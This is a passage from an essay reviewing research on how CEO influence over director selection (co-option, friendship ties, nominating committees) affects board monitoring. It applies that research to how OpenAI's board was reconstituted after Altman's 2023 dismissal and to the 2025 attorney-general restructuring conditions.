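| Capital spending as a share of assets | 0.005 (2.1) | 0.010 (2.0) | −0.006 (−2.4) |

A positive number in the top row means that departures depend less on returns, and a negative number means they depend more.

Independent directors who joined after the chief executive took office are associated with higher executive pay, while earlier appointees are associated with lower pay. The conventional measure, the share of directors who are independent, counts both groups together, so their effects largely cancel out. It also misses change over time. During a chief executive's first ten years, this share stays at around 69%, while independent directors who joined under the chief executive gradually replace the earlier ones.

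Coles and colleagues conclude that once a director is co-opted, formal independence makes no difference to monitoring. The pay figures do not quite fit that conclusion, because only the co-opted directors who pass the independence tests have a clear effect on pay. A simple explanation is that independent directors usually decide the chief executive's pay. A co-opted director who works for the company may be just as friendly to the chief executive but have no vote on the pay committee.

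The results for earlier directors also provide less separate confirmation than they appear to. If the total share of independent directors hardly changes, every seat that leaves the "joined earlier" group goes to the "joined later" group, so the two estimates must have opposite signs and may largely reflect the same finding.

The earlier directors were less lenient than those appointed later, even though many of them had hired the chief executive and people often defend their own choices. This suggests that the tendency to defend one's own choices was not the stronger influence.

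### Attempts to show that co-option is the cause

The most obvious rival explanation is the chief executive's tenure. A chief executive who has lasted ten years is probably powerful for many reasons, and will also have seen much of the board change. Besides adjusting for years in office, Coles and colleagues calculated how much co-option each chief executive's tenure would predict and used only the remainder. On this measure, a board scores high if it has more directors who joined under the chief executive than is normal for that tenure. The main results were similar, although the dismissal result weakened when the regression also allowed other features of the board to affect how strongly departures depended on returns. When they left out co-option, tenure alone had no effect on pay or investment, which is fairly good evidence that the pay result does not just reflect long tenure.

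New directors might also monitor a chief executive less because they do not yet know the company. Adjusting for directors' average time on the board did not change the results.

These checks cannot rule out a cause that nobody measured. A company expanding into a new business, for example, might recruit new directors and raise the chief executive's pay in the same year. Coles and colleagues therefore looked for a change in co-option that companies had not chosen, and found one in the stock exchange rules of 2002. The NYSE and Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, began to require a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short generally added new directors, and because any new director counts as co-opted, the rule raised co-option at those companies.

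Unfortunately, the rule arrived along with many other reforms after the accounting scandals of the time, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Audit committees had to be fully independent, boards had to meet without management, and chief executives had to certify the accounts. Any of these could have changed how boards set pay. To remove their influence, Coles and colleagues used companies that already had an independent majority in 2001, which went through the other reforms without having to add directors. They estimated how steeply pay rises with co-option in each group, and combined the slopes:

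*Effect of co-option = slope at non-compliant companies after the rules − (slope at compliant companies after − slope at compliant companies before)*

In a hypothetical example, the slope at compliant companies rose from 0.2 to 0.3, and the slope at non-compliant companies after the rules was 0.5. The other reforms would account for 0.1 of the 0.5, leaving 0.4 as the effect of co-option.

The actual estimate for pay was 0.84 (3.3), compared with 0.23 in the ordinary regression. For the link between returns and dismissal, it was 8.92 (1.7), compared with 2.00. The estimate for investment had the expected sign and the one for the link between pay and performance changed sign, but both could easily have been due to chance. The test therefore supports two of the four findings, and only the one for pay with much confidence.

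Even that estimate is hard to take at face value. It implies that going from no co-option to full co-option would more than double a chief executive's pay. The method depends on the other reforms having had the same effect at both kinds of company, but companies with few independent directors in 2001 probably had more to change. It also depends on ordinary causes of co-option having stopped distorting the results at non-compliant companies from 2002 to 2010, but directors there kept retiring and joining for the usual reasons long after the rule took effect. The test makes it more likely that co-option raises pay, but I would not rely on it for the size of the effect.

 

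### When a director joined and who proposed the director

Co-option records a date. It says nothing directly about the appointment channel, and the two can come apart in both directions.

Everyone who joins under a sitting chief executive counts as co-opted, including people the chief executive did not want. A hostile shareholder who wins a seat in a contested election adds as much to co-option as a friend of the chief executive would. Coles and colleagues note that chief executives have much less influence over such contests, which are rare. But shareholders also gain seats by agreement. In the disclosures that Ferri and colleagues collected, 9.8% of new independent directors came through shareholders, nearly always under a contract that gave the shareholder a right to name directors.

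The same disclosures suggest that who recommended a director matters, even among directors whom the co-option measure counts alike. Ferri and colleagues followed the new directors' later re-elections. Among those whom the chief executive or another executive had recommended, 20% had more than a fifth of the votes go against them at least once, compared with 14% of those whom independent directors had recommended and 8% of those whom search firms had found. Shareholders tend to vote against directors they see as too close to management, so the difference is an indirect sign that directors recommended by executives are friendlier to management. Either selection or gratitude could explain that friendliness.

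Measured co-option can also understate a chief executive's influence over the board. A chief executive promoted from within may have helped to recruit directors years earlier, as a senior executive, but the measure leaves those directors out. When a chief executive leaves, co-option under the successor starts again from about zero, even if the same people sit on the board and fill vacancies in the same way. The measure can overstate the influence of a founder who has always been chief executive, because almost the entire board is co-opted by definition, even if an outside trust elects most of the directors, as at the AI company Anthropic. If a board dismisses a chief executive who then returns, as happened at OpenAI, the result depends on which starting date one uses.

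Coles and colleagues compared co-option with a more direct measure of influence over appointments, which Shivdasani and Yermack proposed in 1999. It records whether the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. This was true of about 54% of companies in 1998 and 1.9% in 2010, after the exchanges required independent committees. The measure was only weakly correlated with co-option (0.11). When Coles and colleagues used it in place of co-option, it predicted higher investment but had no relationship with pay, the link between pay and performance, or the link between returns and dismissal.

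That finding casts some doubt on the idea that directors are lenient because the chief executive chose them. If they were, a measure of the chief executive's part in the choice should predict leniency at least as well as the date a director joined. However, the measure is crude, since it misses informal influence and barely varies after the reforms. The test based on the 2002 rules raises a similar difficulty, because it relies on directors who joined just as the exchanges were removing chief executives from nominating committees. If those directors were also lenient, either chief executives kept their influence informally, or joining a board under a sitting chief executive makes directors more deferential, whoever chose them.

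Boards chosen in a way that looks more independent are not always tougher. Akyol and Cohen (2013), in *Who Chooses Board Members?*, used disclosures about who had nominated directors and found that companies that used search firms to find directors paid their chief executives significantly more. Companies choose whether to hire a search firm, so the search firms may not be the cause of the higher pay.

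The best remedy would be to measure what share of each board the chief executive proposed. Ferri and colleagues could not do this because companies disclosed a source for only about a quarter of new directors. Researchers still use joining dates, which are available for nearly everyone, and a Temple University data page provides co-option figures for 1996 to 2022. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), for example, describes research that uses these data and links co-option to defences against hostile takeovers across 5,585 company-years.

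## Is executive influence the cause, and can it do good?

A director's joining date does not show whether the chief executive picked them, so the results on co-option alone cannot establish that executives' influence over appointments weakens boards. Other studies use more direct evidence of that influence. Some record who sat on the nominating committee, or what future directors thought of the company before they joined. One examines the point when the stock exchanges made chief executives leave the committee.

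### Whom chief executives bring onto boards

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that companies where the chief executive was involved, by their nominating-committee measure, appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest.

Exchange rules now limit the number of gray directors on most boards, so the findings about independent appointees matter more today. Shivdasani and Yermack found that share prices reacted less favourably to a new independent director when the chief executive had taken part in the selection, so investors evidently expected less of these appointees. The appointees were also more likely to sit on many other boards, which leaves less time for each. But the price reaction reflects investors' expectations rather than the director's performance, and investors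 who already distrusted a company might have reacted poorly to any appointee.

*Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who later became directors of companies they had covered. Analysts publish advice to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, so these directors' opinions were on record before they joined the board. Of their recommendations, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% among all other analysts. They were also worse analysts than their peers, so their optimism probably didn't come from better insight. After appointing them, the companies manipulated their reported earnings more and performed poorly.

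The analysts gave their opinions before they joined the board, so gratitude for a seat cannot explain those opinions, but hope of one might. They were most optimistic when optimism benefited the company most, which could mean either that they were trying to win the company's favor or that the company was looking for people who believed in it. Either way, the board gained an admirer who passed the independence tests. Former analysts are unusual directors, though, and Cohen and colleagues studied whom boards chose without measuring how much the chief executive influenced the choice.

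In an earlier version of their study of who recommends new directors, Ferri and colleagues tested whether chief executives simply recommend people who would be agreeable on any board. On the boards where they had served before, directors recommended by executives had met no more opposition from shareholders than other newcomers. They met more only after joining the board of the executive who had recommended them. Ferri and colleagues conclude that the recommendation affects how a director behaves, perhaps unconsciously. Shareholders may instead have voted against these directors because they saw in the company's disclosure that the chief executive had recommended them.

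They also tested a more charitable explanation, that chief executives know many people and can find better candidates. The directors whom executives recommended had no more board or executive experience than those whom independent directors recommended, and share prices did not rise more when they joined. Over the next three years, however, the directors whom executives recommended were more likely than search-firm recruits to stay on the board and to gain influence by chairing it or one of its committees. Ferri and colleagues warn that boards match candidates to their own needs, so these findings do not show what effect a recommendation has.

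### Successful executives and long-serving directors

In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, successful chief executives stay longer and gain more say over who joins the board. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) found the pattern the model predicts in data from 1918 to 2011. Boards became more independent in the year a company hired a new chief executive, and less independent with each further year the executive stayed.

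An executive's success could therefore come before the friendly board. At companies with co-opted boards, executives receive high pay and their departures are only weakly linked to returns, but a talented executive might get the same treatment from any board. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest interpreting the results of many studies as reflecting both how companies select directors and what those directors then do.

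Directors may also grow lax with time, whoever chose them, and stop asking questions after years of hearing the same presentations. Long-serving chief executives often sit with long-serving directors, so this laxity could be mistaken for loyalty. But directors who joined before the chief executive took office have served longest, and Coles and colleagues found them less lenient than later appointees.

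Pay data make it harder to rule out an executive's success as the reason for a friendly board, because a good executive and a captured board would both lead to high pay. Market value is a better test, because companies with friendly boards should be worth more than others if success brings such boards, but less if the boards monitor executives weakly.

### When a chief executive's friend leaves the board

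In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) looked for ties between directors and chief executives at 2,083 large, medium-sized and small US companies from 2000 to 2007. They counted a tie if the two served together at another company, had once worked for the same company, had attended the same school at the same time, or were both active in the same charity, club or similar body. In a given year, about 16% of directors had at least one tie to the chief executive.

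More powerful chief executives had more ties to their companies' new directors. Fracassi and Tate measured power mainly by the legal defences that protected management from shareholders. An increase of one standard deviation in this protection was associated with 18% more ties among new directors.

Ties between directors and executives can also form without anyone seeking out friends for the board. In 2001, 56% of Citigroup's directors had a tie to the chief executive, Sandy Weill. Several of these ties came from earlier work at Travelers, which had merged with Citi.

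Like earlier researchers, Fracassi and Tate at first found no significant relationship between the number of independent directors and a company's market value. When they stopped counting tied directors as independent, they found a modest positive relationship. This may be another reason why conventional independence predicts so little.

Companies choose their directors, so that comparison has the same weakness as most others. Fracassi and Tate therefore turned to independent directors who had died or had retired at or after the company's official retirement age. They found 151 such departures among directors with ties to the chief executive and 816 among directors without. For each, they measured the company's market value relative to the accounting value of its assets, over roughly two years on either side. They then compared the two groups:

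*Effect of losing a tie = change in value after a tied director leaves − change in value after an untied director leaves*

The table converts their estimates from logarithms into percentages. Unlike the others, the estimate for deaths alone is not adjusted for company size, debt or board make-up.

| Departures compared | Extra rise in value after a tied director left | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
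|---|---|---|
| All deaths and retirements | 7.5% | About 5% |
| Companies with weak shareholder rights | 10.4% | About 3% |
| Companies with strong shareholder rights | 3.9% | About 22% |
| Deaths only | 5.9% | About 12% |

This comparison deals fairly well with both rival explanations. Directors who die or reach retirement age are mostly old, so laxity from age or long service should affect friends of the chief executive and other directors alike. If friendly boards were only a by-product of success, a company should not become more valuable when a friend leaves.

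The size of the effect is harder to believe. Most boards in the sample had about nine members, and 7.5% of a company's value is a lot to attribute to one director. Deaths provide the cleanest evidence, but only 17 of the directors who died had ties to the chief executive. Retirement is less random than death, since companies do not always enforce their age limits and a director might stay to help through a bad period. Fracassi and Tate reply that directors without ties did not show this pattern, and that companies did not recruit more directors with ties when results were poor. The gap between companies with strong and weak shareholder rights could also be due to chance.

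Acquisitions may be one way friendly boards lose money. Chief executives often propose them, but the board has to approve them. Companies with more directors tied to the chief executive made acquisitions more often, and their shareholders lost an average of $473 million when the company announced a bid, about $354 million more than shareholders at other companies. These figures reflect investors' first reactions over three days, and some of the deals may have turned out better than expected.

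Fracassi and Tate did not record who proposed each director. Their study therefore shows that friendship with the chief executive probably weakens a board, but it does not directly show that the chief executive's influence over appointments does.

### Removing the chief executive from the nominating committee

The exchange rules that Coles and colleagues used to study co-option also allow a more direct test. The rules required a fully independent nominating committee as well as an independent majority on the board, so many chief executives lost their formal part in choosing directors. Guo and Masulis (2019) asked in *Board Structure and Monitoring* whether boards then became quicker to dismiss a chief executive for poor results.

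They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009. At the end of 2001, before companies began adjusting to the new rules, 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee and 25% lacked an independent majority on the board. Guo and Masulis matched companies that had to change with similar ones in the same industry that already complied. Their calculation has the same form as Fracassi and Tate's:

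*Effect of the rule = change in the link at companies that had to act − change in the link at companies that already complied*

The "link" here is the amount by which worse results raise the chance of a forced departure in the following year. Guo and Masulis used news reports to identify forced departures, which is more reliable than counting everyone who left before age 60 as forced out. They classified 442 of 1,902 departures as forced. They excluded dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, such as that of Mark Hurd, Apotheker's predecessor at HP, who was dismissed even though HP's shares had done well.

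Before the rules, when a company without an independent nominating committee went from beating the market by 23 percentage points to trailing it by 20, the chance that its chief executive would be forced out rose by 1.7 percentage points. After the rules, the same fall raised the chance by about two points more than before, relative to the change at companies that already complied. The response roughly doubled, though nearly all chief executives would still keep their jobs after such a year. Most of the change came in the worst fifth of results, where shares trailed the market by 45 points on average.

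Guo and Masulis also have a good answer to the problem that other reforms arrived in the same years. The exchanges also required independent audit and pay committees, and companies that had to change those committees showed no detectable change in how they dismissed chief executives. A general shift in attitudes should have affected those companies too.

Almost every company without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee, so the effects of the two requirements are hard to separate. Guo and Masulis looked separately at 925 companies that already had an independent majority, of which 61% lacked an independent nominating committee. The committee was the main thing these companies had to change. The link between results and dismissal still grew stronger, clearly when they measured results by share returns and less certainly when they used profits.

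They then compared two groups of companies that had to change their committee. At 68%, the chief executive had been a member. At the rest, only another insider or a gray director had kept the committee from being independent. Before the rules, boards had responded less to poor results when the chief executive was on the committee. Afterwards, these boards' response to share returns strengthened more than that of the other boards. Their response to profits also appeared to strengthen more, but that difference could have been due to chance.

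This is the best evidence so far that the chief executive's part in selection matters in itself. It also weakens a doubt raised by Coles and colleagues, who found no relationship between whether the chief executive sat on the nominating committee and how closely dismissal was tied to returns. Guo and Masulis had a better measure of dismissal and could compare the same companies before and after the chief executive left the committee.

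However, their results cast some doubt on co-option as a measure. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the number of co-opted independent directors doubled at companies that had lacked an independent majority. Guo and Masulis found that these boards became more responsive to poor results, especially those that had been furthest from a majority and so had the most independent directors to add. If joining under a sitting chief executive made directors lenient, the boards should have become less responsive. Some of the insiders who left may also have been co-opted, which would have limited the rise in co-option. Even so, who controls the appointment seems to matter more than when the director joins.

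The study's findings call for caution for two reasons. The companies that had to change were smaller and had more volatile shares than the others, and matching can correct only for observable differences. The comparison also depends partly on a fall in forced departures at the companies that already complied, during a period that included the financial crisis. Guo and Masulis have to assume that the companies that had to change would have followed the same trend without the requirement.

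The rules also did not stop friends of the chief executive from joining boards. *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance* (Wintoki and Xi, 2019) found that companies responded to the reforms by replacing insiders with outside directors who had ties to the chief executive. Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with such ties. If boards became stricter while the newcomers remained friendly, the improvement may have come from chief executives losing their say in renomination. Guo and Masulis point out that independent directors have less reason to fear displeasing a chief executive who has no such say. They did not test this separately from the effect on who joined, but it fits the finding that Chinese directors dissented more once they could no longer serve another term.

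### Fraud, and the difference between a friend and an appointee

Friendship and appointment are hard to separate because chief executives often appoint their friends. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured the two separately for US listed companies. One measure covered directors and top executives appointed during the chief executive's time in office. The other covered ties through past jobs, education and social organisations.

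Anyone studying fraud sees only the cases that come to light:

*Detected frauds = frauds committed × share detected*

Suppose that 10 in every 100 companies where the chief executive has appointed most of the senior people commit fraud, and 40% of those frauds come to light. Suppose that among other companies, 5 in every 100 commit fraud and 80% of those frauds come to light. Each group then has four known frauds per 100 companies, so counting known frauds would show no difference, even though fraud is twice as common in the first group.

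Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated the effects of ties through appointment separately from those of ties through jobs, education and clubs. Ties through appointment were associated with a higher likelihood of committing fraud and a lower likelihood of detection. They also made dismissal less likely after discovery. In a 2013 version of the study, described by CPA Practice Advisor (2013), a chief executive who had appointed all four of the other top executives was 30% less likely to be dismissed than one who had appointed none of them. The other ties had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

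So for fraud, an appointee seems more dangerous than a friend, while Fracassi and Tate found that friends matter for a company's value. Both findings can be right. A friend might go along with an expensive acquisition but refuse to help conceal a crime, whereas someone who owes their job to the chief executive has more to lose by speaking up.

The result is weaker evidence about overseers than it first appears, because it combines directors with subordinate executives whom the chief executive can fire, and the 30% figure concerns only those executives. Appointments also accumulate with time in office, so the measure shares some of the weaknesses of co-option. Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so separating the commission of fraud from its detection always depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

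Newer research has mostly examined whether co-option is linked to other outcomes. Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, examined 9,620 annual reports from 1,076 US companies and found that companies with more co-opted boards wrote less clearly, especially when their managers were less able. *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links co-option to weaker performance on social responsibility. These studies add less confirmation than readers might expect from their number, because they all use directors' joining dates to measure co-option. If that measure partly reflects something else about a company, each new study can repeat the same mistake.

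### The case for friendly boards

A lenient board may sometimes serve shareholders better than a strict one. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor chief executives. Both jobs require information, much of it from the chief executive. An executive who admits to a plan's weak points gets better advice, but also gives the board grounds to interfere. If the board is likely to interfere, the executive may prefer to say little, and the board then does both jobs badly.

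A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A chief executive knows about problems in a large project. If the board learns of them, its advice will add $20 million to the company's value, and the chief executive will personally gain the equivalent of $2 million. An informed board may also overrule the chief executive. That would save the company a further $60 million but cost the chief executive the equivalent of $10 million in pay, status and control. A board that knows nothing of the problems can neither help nor overrule anyone usefully. The chief executive gains by telling the board when

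*$10 million × chance that the board overrules < $2 million*

The chance therefore has to be below 20%.

| Board | Chance that it overrules once informed | Does the chief executive tell it? | Expected gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules | 0% | Yes | $20 million |
| Friendly | 15% | Yes | $29 million |
| Tough | 50% | No | $0 |
| Tough, with its own sources of information | 50% | It makes no difference | $50 million |

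The friendly board does better than the tough one, although the tough one would be worth more if it knew the facts. The friendly board also does better than one that never overrules anyone, so the argument does not support complete deference.

As the last row shows, friendliness has value here only because the chief executive controls the information. If the directors can question staff, hire their own experts or receive reports that the chief executive cannot edit, the tough board is the best of the four. A company that worries about candour can therefore give its directors better access to information instead of choosing friendlier directors. The directors may still miss some things, because an executive's private doubts about a plan do not appear in any report.

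Researchers rarely hear what executives tell their boards, so they must test the theory indirectly. Some of the evidence counts against it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that co-opted directors attend fewer meetings and take part in fewer discussions, which we would not expect if they contributed mainly advice. Fracassi and Tate considered whether friends give better advice, but found that companies became more valuable after the friends left. Any benefit from candour was therefore smaller, on average, than the harm. Their results for companies with strong shareholder rights are less clear, and friendly directors may do little damage where shareholders can discipline management themselves.

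The argument about innovation rests on job security, not candour. A new product may lose money for years, so a chief executive who expects to be dismissed after one bad year has reason not to develop one. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* argues that executives with more co-opted boards are better protected from dismissal and can concentrate on risky, long-term projects. It also describes the opposite possibility, that protected executives choose a "quiet life" and avoid effort.

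This argument changes how to read Guo and Masulis, who measured share returns over twelve months and treated a stronger response to poor returns as better monitoring. Some of the additional dismissals probably removed weak executives, but others may have punished executives for investments that had not yet paid off. Monitoring improved only to the extent that a very bad year reveals a bad executive. Most of the effect came from companies whose shares had trailed the market by tens of percentage points, so that assumption is reasonable in many cases, but not all.

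### How far the results apply to safety

The studies cover dismissal, pay, investment, acquisitions, market value, fraud, financial reporting and social responsibility. None measures safety at an AI developer, and most count a board as good if it serves shareholders. An overseer responsible for safety may have to delay a product that would make shareholders richer. A board that responds faster to falling share prices could give the chief executive more reason to release the product early.

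The evidence on misconduct is closer to a safety overseer's work, because it concerns executives who hide things and people who fail to stop them. Besides the research on fraud, it includes a finding by Guo and Masulis about dismissals they excluded. After the reforms, companies that had to move to an independent majority dismissed more chief executives for earlier violations of law or company rules than companies that already had one. This suggests that independent directors act on misconduct as well as on poor returns. But law and company rules defined those violations in advance, whereas a safety overseer may have to decide whether a risk is acceptable before anyone has broken a rule.

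Adams and Ferreira's argument may apply more strongly to safety than to ordinary business decisions. Test results and early warnings start inside the company, and an executive who expects the overseers to halt a release has a strong reason to describe this evidence selectively. Friendlier overseers might be told more but would be less likely to act on it. If the staff who run the tests sent the results directly to the overseers, the overseers would depend less on the chief executive's willingness to share them.

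## How were OpenAI's overseers chosen after November 2023?

Companies rarely publish the conversations in which they choose directors. Some of OpenAI's became public because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in California saw private messages about the board. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and that Musk said he planned to appeal. The messages are the best evidence of how much say Altman had in choosing his overseers, which the verdict on Musk's legal claims does not settle.

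### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose board later also controlled a business. Sam Altman was a founding director and became chief executive in 2019. By November 2023 the board had six members. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who, like McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had left the board in March, and the remaining directors disagreed for months about who should fill the vacancies.

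On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. Their four votes were a majority on the six-member board. If two allies of Altman had filled the empty seats earlier that year, the vote could have been a four-four tie.

Toner later said that, after years of what she saw as dishonesty, the four could no longer believe what Altman told them. In October 2023 she had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. Fortune (2024) also reports her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board that oversaw him. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

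Altman had also once chosen some of his own overseers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who found that Altman had promised Brockman and Sutskever he would resign as chief executive if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the promise, though Altman denied making it in exchange for the job and Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed when it found out, because its chief executive had in effect appointed a second board of two people who worked for him. The promise did not help in 2023, because Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, while Brockman quit in protest at the dismissal.

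### Bargaining over the new board

Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the episode, found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. That instability put Altman in a strong position to bargain. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, directors concede seats to a chief executive whose departure would hurt the company. OpenAI's directors conceded most of the board's seats at once, after they had dismissed him.

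Altman wanted the directors who had dismissed him to resign, while they wanted an outside investigation of the allegations against him and a new board independent enough to oversee it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, including that the old board be removed and a new one vetted with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. According to California Insider, Altman testified that he went back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Both accounts can be true, since a board can invite someone back and still have to meet his terms.

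On November 21, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Microsoft had a very large financial stake in OpenAI but no formal role in governing it. An earlier release of the messages blacked out the candidates' names. GeekWire reports on the unredacted version and names 14 people the group discussed, besides the three who eventually formed the board.

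Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, but dropped the idea after Nadella mentioned Gordon's connections to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, among others, and she became a director the following March. Smith and Scott suggested current and former executives of companies such as Netflix, Coinbase and Eventbrite. Scott also suggested himself, not very seriously, and Nadella disliked the idea.

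Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That is a sensible aim for a business partner. The exchange also shows how whoever proposes overseers can decide which risks those overseers will be good at spotting, without asking any of them for loyalty.

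By the evening Altman had proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the negotiations, and added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept this. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

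Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a charity's board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, but Altman was asking for Microsoft's agreement before he gave his own, so an objection from Nadella could affect the outcome even without legal force.

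The messages show that Altman helped to propose the new directors and could veto them by refusing to come back. He had also made the old directors' departure a condition of his return. An independent appointment channel rules out all three forms of influence. Still, Altman does not appear to have been free to pick his overseers. He wrote about Summers as someone he would put up with, which suggests that the other side had asked for Summers or at least preferred him. D'Angelo, who had just voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and Altman temporarily lost his own.

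Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Taylor became its chair.

### The new directors review the old directors' decision

The investigation that the departing directors had asked for began on December 8, 2023, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. The board then consisted only of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee's members had to come from those three. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

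The firm found that the old board's public statement had accurately explained its reasons for removing Altman, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. But it also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The special committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board did so unanimously.

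Taylor and Summers were poorly placed to oversee this review. They owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, and a finding against him could have set off another such crisis. Even a director who felt no gratitude might have wanted to avoid that. D'Angelo had the opposite bias, because a finding against Altman would have vindicated his vote. His support for the result therefore carries some weight, although he may have decided that a second dismissal was impractical.

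Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake". He says it looked only at narrow claims of possible criminality and produced no published report. That seems too harsh for the summary, since a board bent on clearing Altman would be unlikely to have included so much support for the people who dismissed him. But the summary leaves out what Altman allegedly said or did, so outsiders cannot judge whether the directors were right to distrust him.

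It is unclear what later directors know about the review's findings. Altman told the New Yorker's reporters he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on them. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". If the new directors were not briefed, they have been overseeing a chief executive without a full account of why their predecessors dismissed him. Some directors said that doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

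### New directors, and one who became an executive

On March 8, 2024, the day it announced the findings, OpenAI added three directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman also rejoined the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman would too, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only Altman, and later lists of directors do not include Brockman.

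OpenAI (2024) attributed the choices to the new members' experience in leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, and called the appointments a first step in expanding the board. It did not say who had proposed the new members. Evidence at the trial showed that Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann to Altman in November, although someone else may have thought of her independently.

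Three more directors joined over the following year: Paul Nakasone, a retired general, in June 2024; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in August; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who chairs the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, in January 2025.

In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, so he was helping to oversee the safety of products he was responsible for releasing. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become an independent committee of the board, and Altman left it that September. Peters reported in The Verge that the members after the change were Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee can delay a model's launch over safety concerns, and the company's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models.

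In 2025, after about a year as a director, Simo agreed to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications, reporting to Altman. There is no sign that she had the job in mind when she voted as a director. But other directors may hope for a senior job, and Altman is best able to offer one.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise capital more easily. Because it was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, it needed both states' attorneys general not to object. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions in detail, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes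 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones.

Several terms affect who oversees the company:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. This lasts as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which only its own board can decide to give up.
- A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, and OpenAI Group's board decides whether any other relationship could compromise their judgment.
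- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve on the Foundation's board only.

On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is probably the strongest answer to concerns about directors who serve on both boards, because the two boards have the same legal goal on these matters.

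The agreement is much weaker on appointments. It regulates how the Foundation chooses the company's directors but not how it chooses its own. As at many nonprofits, the Foundation's sitting directors elect new ones. Altman is a sitting director, so unless he abstains, he can vote on who joins the board that oversees his company. The agreement does require a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, but this requirement applies to OpenAI Group, whose directors the Foundation appoints anyway.

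The overlap between the boards also weakens the Foundation's power to remove OpenAI Group's directors. To remove the whole board, most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote against themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, provided by outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

Kolter has more protection than the others because both agreements name him as the committee's first chair, but neither says how long he keeps the post. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, and must notify Delaware of significant changes in governance. Under these terms, replacing him with a chair who has the same powers would clearly not require notice to California, and might not require notice to Delaware.

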